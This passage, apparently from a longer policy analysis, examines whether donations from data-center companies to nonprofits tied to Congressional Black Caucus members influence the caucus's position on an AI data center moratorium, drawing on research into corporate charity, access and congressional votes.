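Sewell, Carson and Watson Coleman are among the cosponsors of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Sewell, who chairs the foundation's board, announced her support on July 21 in *Rep. Sewell Cosponsors Legislation to Pause AI Data Center Construction* (2026). Her office cited data centers' enormous demand for water and other public resources, including in her district, where developers want to build the Bessemer campus. Sewell doesn't reject the technology. In a statement quoted in the Alabama Political Reporter's *Rep. Sewell cosponsors Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), she said innovation must lift up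 "every community".

McClellan called the electricity bill "a good first step" in June, before committee leaders narrowed it to data centers. She has a particular interest in the subject because, as a state legislator, she sponsored the Virginia Clean Economy Act, a 2020 law that requires Dominion, the state's largest utility, to supply only renewable electricity by 2045. Each new data center that Dominion serves increases the amount of renewable power the utility has to find. McClellan also sits on the House subcommittee on energy, where she can help write the next version of the bill.

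The caucus's senators split over the bill. All 100 senators voted on September 30 on whether to take it up, and Warnock was the only caucus member among the four Democrats in favor, so the caucus's other senators must have voted no. The House vote was 417–3, so at most three caucus members opposed the bill there. The caucus is therefore much closer to agreement on electricity costs than the Senate vote suggests. Its members disagreed over whether to accept a weak bill, and some of the senators who voted no may well have wanted a stronger one.

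Members who favor development are harder to identify because they can oppose a moratorium without doing anything, while supporters can cosponsor a bill. The public record will therefore make the caucus look more skeptical of data centers than it is. Representative Troy Carter's appearance with Meta's president at the September conference suggests an interest in what the company can offer, but it doesn't show that he endorses its projects.

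Jeffries is probably the most important member to watch. He is the caucus's choice for Speaker, and in that job he would have a great deal of control over which data center bills reach a vote. In December 2025 he created the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, and in his statement at the time he urged a balance between helping AI companies and stopping "bad actors" from exploiting the technology. The statement was about AI in general, so his view of a moratorium is still unclear, though it sounds closer to Third Way's position than to Sanders's.

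Outside Congress, the NAACP has been among the most active civil rights groups on the issue. It announced a two-day strategy summit in Washington on AI data centers for advocates, researchers and regional leaders, according to Axios. In its lawsuit over the Southaven turbines, the NAACP asks a court to enforce an existing law, the Clean Air Act. Someone could support that lawsuit and still welcome a data center with a cleaner power supply. The environmental justice leaders who spoke at the foundation's conference in September called for better regulation to keep energy bills down, which is also compatible with either a halt or conditions on growth.

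The caucus could probably agree most easily on public disclosure and a stronger rule on electricity costs, while leaving members free to support or oppose the moratorium. This position would satisfy McClellan without asking Sewell or Carson to withdraw from the moratorium bill. But it would disappoint residents who want construction to stop now, and it would not settle the question that most divides Democrats.

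### What the midterms changed

When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the moratorium bill, the Associated Press' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described it as unlikely to advance in either house. Republicans controlled both and could prevent a vote. News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026) reported that critics of data centers had no obvious next step even after the House passed the electricity bill in September.

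The Democratic victory in November gives the bill's supporters much more control over the agenda. On November 17, current and incoming House Democrats demanded a national moratorium at a press conference that the advocacy group Food & Water Watch hosted outside the Capitol. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) quotes speakers including Representatives Jim McGovern of Massachusetts and Chellie Pingree of Maine, and newly elected members Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan.

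McGovern and Pingree matter because of the committees they may soon lead:

- McGovern is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which most important bills reach the House floor.
- Pingree is in line to chair the subcommittee that writes the Interior Department's budget. The same subcommittee funds the Environmental Protection Agency, so she could try to use a spending bill to stop the agency from weakening public notice of air pollution permits.
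- Frank Pallone of New Jersey, who also supports a moratorium, is the top Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee. As chairman, he could hold hearings on the moratorium bill and bring it to a committee vote.

These lawmakers could get Congress to seriously consider a national moratorium for the first time, but they probably can't make it law before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Trump has pushed for more data centers and would almost certainly veto a moratorium. Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him, and Democrats are unlikely to win enough Republican votes.

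A bill on electricity costs has much better prospects. The version that passed the House would write into law parts of Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary agreement in which technology companies and utilities promised to keep the cost of new power infrastructure off other customers' bills. Trump would find it awkward to veto a bill built on his own policy, though he might object if Democrats made it mandatory. Senate Democrats are also likely to need Republican votes to reach 60, which gives them a reason to keep some of the flexibility that Schumer criticized.

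The caucus will have more bargaining power in the House than it had in October, when Democrats were in the minority and its members could not change the outcome by withholding their votes. If they withheld their votes from a data center bill now, Democratic leaders would almost certainly need Republican votes to pass it. Members could demand, for example, that an electricity bill cover smaller urban data centers or restrict on-site gas turbines.

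The election may also have made more Democrats willing to confront the industry. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites a Newsweek analysis which found that the lawmakers who had most strongly supported faster data center development were the most likely to lose their seats. This doesn't establish that they lost because of data centers. Faster development was the Trump administration's policy, and Republicans who supported it could have lost for many other reasons in a Democratic landslide.

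Still, lawmakers often act on what they believe an election meant, even when the evidence is weak. A caucus member who would have avoided the subject of data centers in September may now see some political risk in having no position.

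## Whether the money changes policy

Critics of the companies' gifts rely on an argument with four steps, though they rarely spell them all out:

1. Companies with a stake in data centers give to nonprofits led by caucus members because they want something from those members.
2. The gifts get them more time with members than they would otherwise have.
3. That access changes what members support.
4. The caucus will therefore be softer on data centers than its voters want.

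Research on money in Congress supports the claims about motive and access fairly well. There is much less support for the claim that access changes what lawmakers do, and the rest of the argument depends on that claim.

### Why companies give

The best evidence on motive comes from *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020). The paper looks for links between members of Congress and the recipients of grants made by 324 charitable foundations of large US companies between 1998 and 2014.

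A nonprofit with a lawmaker on its board was more than four times as likely to get a grant as one of similar size in the same state and field. This doesn't establish a political motive, since lawmakers may join the boards of well-run charities that companies would support anyway. The researchers therefore followed the same pairs of companies and nonprofits over time. Lawmakers change committees and companies change what they lobby on, so a board member can become more useful to a company while the charity stays the same. For each additional issue that the company lobbied on and the lawmaker's committees covered, the chance of a grant rose by about 3.5% in relative terms. That increase is small, since a given company had only about a 0.4% chance of giving to a given nonprofit in any year, but the quality of the charity's work can't easily explain it.

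Grants to charities in a House member's district also fell when the member left Congress, then recovered as the successor gained seniority. Donations from company PACs followed the same pattern.

Bertrand and colleagues compared corporate charity with PAC donations to estimate what share of the charity is political. When the overlap between a company's lobbying and a representative's committee work grew by 10%, the company's PAC donations to that representative grew by about 6.4%, while its charitable grants in the district grew by about 0.4%, one sixteenth as much. If PAC donations are entirely political and politically motivated charity responds just as strongly to the overlap, then about one sixteenth of corporate charity, or 6.3%, is political. The margin of error runs from 2.7% to 10.4%. The estimate would double if a committee seat raised the value of PAC donations twice as much as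 the value of political charity.

This percentage can't reliably be applied to Shaw's $1.6 million to estimate the political portion, which would come to about $100,000. The 6.3% average includes grants to hospitals and food banks with no ties to any lawmaker. The share is probably much higher for a foundation that has ten lawmakers on its board and offers sponsors contact with caucus members. The study also covered only grants by companies' charitable foundations, while Shaw counted gifts that the companies themselves reported under the lobbying law.

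In the study by Bertrand and colleagues, the link between committee work and giving was at least 30% to 40% stronger for committee leaders. Caucus members expect to chair key House committees from January. If the four companies give partly to reach powerful lawmakers, their gifts to the two nonprofits should rise in 2027. The first figures for that year are due by July 30. A rise would be evidence about the companies' motives but not about what they got in return, which the study could not measure.

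### What a donation does for access

In the summer of 2013, the liberal advocacy group CREDO Action asked 191 House offices for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. The representatives all belonged to one party, and none had cosponsored the bill. Everyone CREDO planned to send had donated to political campaigns, but it told only 64 offices this in its emails, chosen at random. In its emails to the other 127, it described the attendees as concerned constituents.

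Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, compared the responses.

| Most senior person offered | Told "donors" | Told "constituents" |
|---|---|---|
| Representative or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official, including those above | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

Identifying the visitors as donors didn't get them more meetings, but it got them meetings with more senior people. The top row represents only eight offices in one group and three in the other, but a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. Prior friendships between donors and lawmakers can't explain it either, because CREDO chose the offices at random.

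The experiment applies only partly to the caucus. CREDO's members had given to campaigns. Lawmakers need campaign money to stay in office, and they can't spend a scholarship fund on advertising. But CREDO changed only a few words in an email. A company that sponsors a conference may get to know lawmakers in person, which probably helps it more than the word "donors" helped strangers.

A gift probably adds less to Meta's access than to a small company's, because officials already want Meta's investment. But lawmakers have limited time, and the time they spend on donors leaves less for residents who live beside a data center.

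### Whether access changes votes

CREDO wanted cosponsors as well as meetings. Nine representatives signed on during the experiment, at the same rate in both groups. Kalla and Broockman considered nine too few to draw a conclusion about whether access changes policy.

There is far more research on votes, and most of it gives little support to the idea that donors buy them. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, reviewed nearly 40 studies of PAC donations and votes in Congress. In about three out of four tests, the donations had no statistically significant effect or were linked to less support for the donor's side.

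The main difficulty in this research is that donors give to lawmakers who already agree with them. If a bank gives to a lawmaker who has always voted with banks, the donation and the vote will match even if the money changed nothing. Ansolabehere and colleagues studied how often House members sided with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, between 1978 and 1994. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most two points on a 100-point scale, while electing a Republican instead of a Democrat changed the score by more than 30 points. To account for members' existing views, the researchers then compared each member only with that member's own record in other years, and the effect of donations disappeared.

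They also asked why companies give so little if donations work so well. Defense contractors and their employees gave $13.2 million in the 2000 election, and the government bought about $134 billion in goods and services from the industry that year. If donations that small reliably bought influence, companies would give much more.

The same reasoning applies to the caucus's nonprofits. The law doesn't cap what Meta can give a charity, and Meta plans to spend more than $50 billion on one site in Louisiana. If gifts reliably reduced lawmakers' opposition, Meta would have good reason to give far more than $250,000 per nonprofit. The size of the gifts suggests that Meta expects only a modest return, although it might also worry that a huge gift would attract attention and scare lawmakers away.

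Some donations may still have been a bargain. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite an estimate that $192,000 from the sugar industry saved its subsidies in a 1985 House vote. The subsidies survived 267–146, but by that estimate they would have lost 203–210 without the donations. The subsidies went on to cost consumers about $1 billion a year. Few voters follow sugar policy, so a lawmaker could help the industry at little political risk.

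Data centers get far more attention than sugar did, which should make it harder for donors to win a vote on a moratorium. If the gifts have any effect, it is probably on details that are as obscure as sugar was. Few voters would notice if a bill's threshold moved from 25 megawatts to 100, or if the bill left out gas turbines that a company runs for itself.

Studies of recorded votes would also miss much of what the caucus is doing now, because it is trying to settle its position before any bill reaches the floor. If a donor persuaded members to leave a subject out, the votes would not show it, and there may be no public record of which proposals the caucus dropped or why.

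### When nonprofits repeat their donors' arguments

Federal agencies must publish most proposed regulations, invite comments and consider them before issuing final rules. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) used comments on federal regulations from 2003 to 2016 to study what happens after a company's charitable foundation gives money to a nonprofit.

A nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same regulation as a company if it had received a grant from the company's foundation in the previous year. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than other comments did, especially in the year after the grant. When a company's recent grantees had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to what the company had written. This is better evidence of an effect on policy than anything in the research on votes, though an agency can discuss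 a company's arguments and still reject them.

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Nonprofits may change their comments in return for money, or companies may give to nonprofits that already agree with them on a particular rule, which helps those groups to comment. They point out that even in the second case, an agency that doesn't know about the money can be misled into thinking the company and the nonprofit are independent of each other.

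The foundation has said that it takes no position on regulatory matters, so this route is less likely in its case. But the caucus, like the agency, hears from nonprofits and may not know who funds them. The companies' gifts to other groups could therefore matter more than their gifts to the foundation.

Utilities gave money to some local NAACP chapters and then asked for their support on rules that favored fossil fuels. This happened often enough that the NAACP's national office published a paper denouncing the practice. In another case, a judge struck down New York City's ban on large sugary drinks and cited legal briefs from the local NAACP chapter and the Hispanic Federation, both of which had received money from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo.

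### Civil rights groups and net neutrality

The closest precedent for the current dispute is the fight over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all online content equally. In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission was deciding whether to regulate internet service more like a utility, under Title II of the Communications Act. Providers such as Comcast and Verizon opposed this, as did the NAACP, the National Urban League and several other civil rights groups. The civil rights groups told the commission that "we do not believe that the door to Title II should be opened", as quoted in The Nation's *Leading Civil Rights Group Just Sold Out on Net Neutrality*.

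The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, looked into the Urban League's ties to the providers. Comcast's foundation gave the league and its affiliates almost $2 million in 2012 and 2013, and Verizon's gave the league nearly $590,000. Together they gave about $1.3 million a year, a little more than the four technology companies have been giving the caucus's nonprofits. Comcast, Verizon and AT&T executives also sat on the league's board. David Cohen, the Comcast executive, published a blog post against the utility approach. A month later Marc Morial, the league's president, published a column taking much the same position.

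The league replied that no donor had influenced its views, and Comcast called the suggestion "offensive". The civil rights groups also had their own reason to oppose heavier regulation, which they believed would discourage companies from building broadband in places that lacked it. That belief is understandable for a group concerned about Black communities, even if one disagrees with it.

The National Hispanic Media Coalition's case is more revealing because the group went against a donor. Verizon stopped all donations to the coalition after the group came out for net neutrality in 2009, according to Jessica Gonzalez, the group's general counsel. But the coalition kept taking money from Comcast while opposing Comcast's position. "They will not buy policy positions from us," Gonzalez told the newsroom. If Gonzalez's account is right, Verizon expected something for its money, and the coalition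 was willing to lose a donor.

The commission adopted the utility approach despite the civil rights groups' support for the providers. After Donald Trump took office, its new chairman set out to reverse the decision. The Intercept (2017) reported that the NAACP, the Urban League and others then wrote a joint letter criticizing the existing classification. Their position had stayed broadly the same under two administrations, which is equally consistent with sincere belief and a lasting relationship with donors.

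Past donations are a poor guide to where these groups stand now. The NAACP is suing over the turbines in Southaven. The director of Color of Change, a Black advocacy group, called the older civil rights groups "severely compromised" on net neutrality. Color of Change wants a halt to data centers, and in its petition, *No New Data Centers*, it argues that AI companies are forcing Black communities to "bankroll the boom".

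### When recipients oppose their donors' interests

Representative Terri Sewell, who chairs the foundation's board, is the hardest case for the critics to explain because she cosponsors the bill that would stop the foundation's donors from building data centers. If the gifts had bought the loyalty of the foundation's leaders, she should have been among the first to side with the donors.

Critics can reply that cosponsoring the bill carried little political risk for her. In July Republicans controlled both houses and the moratorium had no chance of passing, so she could please worried constituents in Bessemer without hurting any company. This objection has some merit, but companies dislike bills that make a moratorium look respectable, and a member who wanted to protect donors could have stayed silent. If Democratic leaders bring the bill to a vote next year, that vote will be a much better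 test of whether the money changes policy.

Shaw (2026), in *House Dems’ Super PAC Attacks Republicans Over Data Center Money*, found that House Majority PAC, the main outside spending group allied with House Democratic leaders, had run ads against the data center industry in at least nine House races since late September. One ad called Representative Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin "Data Center Derrick". Over the same period, the PAC took more than $10 million from donors with financial ties to data centers, including a Microsoft director and the chief executive of the chip company AMD.

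That is about six times what the four companies gave the caucus's nonprofits in 18 months, yet the PAC attacked data centers within a few weeks of receiving it. The PAC evidently thought the attacks would win seats, and it cared more about that than about pleasing its donors. This fits the finding that lawmakers care most about their voters and their party.

But the ads don't show what policy will follow. The donors may have wanted a Democratic House for other reasons, or may expect Democratic leaders to be reasonable after the election. The PAC's own ads also imply that money buys votes. In one, the PAC accused Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan of taking nearly $200,000 from data center interests before voting for a tax break for developers. If that sequence is enough to condemn Huizenga, Democrats who take the industry's money will have trouble explaining why they should be judged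 differently.

### What the caucus's voters want

To show that gifts had made the caucus too soft, critics would need to know what it would have done without them. Polling offers only a rough guide. About two thirds of Black respondents in the September poll opposed a data center in their area, but that question wasn't about national policy. Someone who doesn't want a data center nearby might favor a moratorium, a stricter electricity law or just a different site.

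A decision not to support a moratorium would be weak evidence that the donations influenced the caucus. Members might reject a moratorium because it would end construction jobs, because Trump would veto it, or because they prefer a bill that could pass. It would be more suspicious if the caucus said nothing about policies on costs or disclosure, since these are popular with its members and would still let the companies build.

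### The case for the gifts

The gifts pay for valuable things. A student from a poor family who spends a year working in Congress benefits regardless of Amazon's motive, and Congress gains staff who know communities it has often ignored. Internships in Washington have long favored people whose parents could support them, so staff there would probably be less diverse without sponsors.

This is a strong argument for accepting money but a weaker one for selling access along with it. The foundation could take Amazon's money for fellowships without offering any sponsor a speaking slot or a place on a panel. Some companies would probably give less without those perks, and the drop would be a fair measure of what the access is worth to them.

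Lawmakers also need to hear from companies, which know the most about their own data centers. A caucus that met only with opponents would write worse policy. Trujillo reported that the foundation let both sides speak in September. The fair objection is that one side can buy more time with lawmakers.

Amazon's giving peaked well before the current dispute, which also makes a bargain over data centers unlikely. But a company can cultivate lawmakers for years without knowing exactly when it will need them, and the relationship could still help the company when members discuss data centers.

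### Who funds the opponents

Groups that oppose data centers have donors too. Power the Future, a pro-energy advocacy group, has asked Congress to investigate what it calls a "billionaire-funded, and potentially foreign-backed" campaign against data centers, according to Fox News. The group named the Sierra Club, Earthjustice, and Food & Water Watch, which hosted the November press conference where House Democrats demanded a moratorium.

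The evidence for a coordinated campaign is weak. Power the Future pointed to more than $13 million that environmental donors gave to three funds. But those funds support many causes, and Fox News said it was unclear whether the donors had data centers in mind. Power the Future also counted 188 local opposition groups in 24 states, though its founder, Daniel Turner, accepted that some opposition may come from legitimate local concerns.

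Some Republicans went further and asked the FBI to investigate the opposition as a Chinese influence operation. Collins (2026), in *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop*, pointed out that Republicans lead 55% of the opposition. About two thirds of the public shares this view, which is hard to attribute to paid organizers, although they can help residents fill a hearing room.

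Still, the opponents include skilled lobbyists. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, describes in *How We Rallied a Big Coalition* how it organized others to stop the "Protect American AI Act", a bill from Representative Michael Baumgartner of Washington. The case for scrutinizing Meta's gifts also applies to the funding for this work.

The sides differ in two important ways, how much money they have and what their donors stand to gain. Moore (2026) reported in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* that Build American AI, which says it has $50 million for pro-data-center campaigns, is backed by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president. A company like Meta stands to profit directly from favorable rules, while most people who give to an environmental group earn nothing if a data center isn't built. But environmental donors aren't necessarily better judges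 of what Black communities need, since a national climate group may care more about stopping a gas plant than about jobs in a poor county.

### The critique from the Black left

Writers on the Black left argue that the problem goes beyond a few badly timed donations. Black Agenda Report's *The r(AI)cial Divide of Big Tech and Data Center Buildout* (2026), an essay by Anthony Karefa Rogers-Wright published 12 days after Shaw's article, argues that technology companies have absorbed much of the US political system, including lawmakers in both parties and mainstream environmental groups. Rogers-Wright says these groups have let companies buy them. As a result, he argues, companies and officials treat Black, Indigenous and poor communities as "sacrifice zones", places that bear the pollution so that others can have the benefits.

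The site had made a related charge when it republished Sludge's earlier story, saying in its introduction that the foundation supports a "Black political class" that does "the bidding of the oligarchy". On this account, companies can influence politics without trading gifts for votes. They pay for the fellowships that start political careers and the conferences where politicians meet, so the people who rise tend to be comfortable with companies. Those people's views may be sincere and still differ from the views of the people they represent.

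This is a more plausible account of how money influences policy than a secret bargain, and studies of donations and votes could easily miss it. A lawmaker who has been comfortable with corporate donors for 20 years won't vote differently when one of them gives a little more. But the theory is very hard to test, because someone who holds it can treat Troy Carter's appearance with Meta's president as proof and dismiss Sewell's support for a moratorium as just for show.

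Rogers-Wright and Power the Future also make nearly opposite accusations about environmental groups. He says technology companies have captured some of them, while Power the Future says wealthy donors pay them to fight data centers. They can't both be right about the same groups, which is a good reason to look at what a group does before drawing conclusions from its funding.

### Telling influence from shared interest

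Carter's relationship with Meta shows why influence is hard to prove. Meta announced its Louisiana project in late 2024, before any of the gifts in Shaw's total, so a Louisiana congressman had good reason to take an interest in the company even without a donation to the foundation. If Carter opposes a moratorium, he may simply want the investment for his state.

To separate influence from shared interest, we would need to know what members would have done without the gifts. Some evidence would help:

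- **Earlier positions.** If members held the same views before they dealt with the companies, the gifts probably didn't create them. A sudden change after a private meeting, with no new project or change in local opinion, would be harder to explain innocently.
- **Similar members.** Researchers could compare the lawmakers on the foundation's board with other caucus members from similar districts. With only about ten on the board, the comparison could detect only a large difference.
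- **Drafts.** An exemption in the caucus's policy that used a company's own words would be good evidence. Emails about how it got there would be better still.
- **The companies' response to Sewell.** The next LD-203 reports will cover the five months after she announced her support for the moratorium. A sharp cut in gifts to the foundation would suggest that the companies had expected something from its leaders, as Verizon apparently did from the Hispanic coalition. If they kept giving, that would count against a simple exchange, though they might still value the relationship.

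The appearance of influence is a separate problem, whatever this evidence shows. In *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 campaign finance case, the Supreme Court treated the appearance of corruption as a legitimate concern alongside corruption itself. Even if the caucus rejects a moratorium for excellent reasons, many constituents will wonder whether the $1.6 million influenced the decision, and members won't be able to prove that it didn't.

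The foundation, the institute and the caucus could reduce that suspicion without giving up much or admitting that the gifts had changed a vote. The foundation and the institute could decline new money from the four companies until the caucus has settled its position, or publish what each sponsor paid and what it received in return. The caucus could publish a list of the companies and advocacy groups it consulted.
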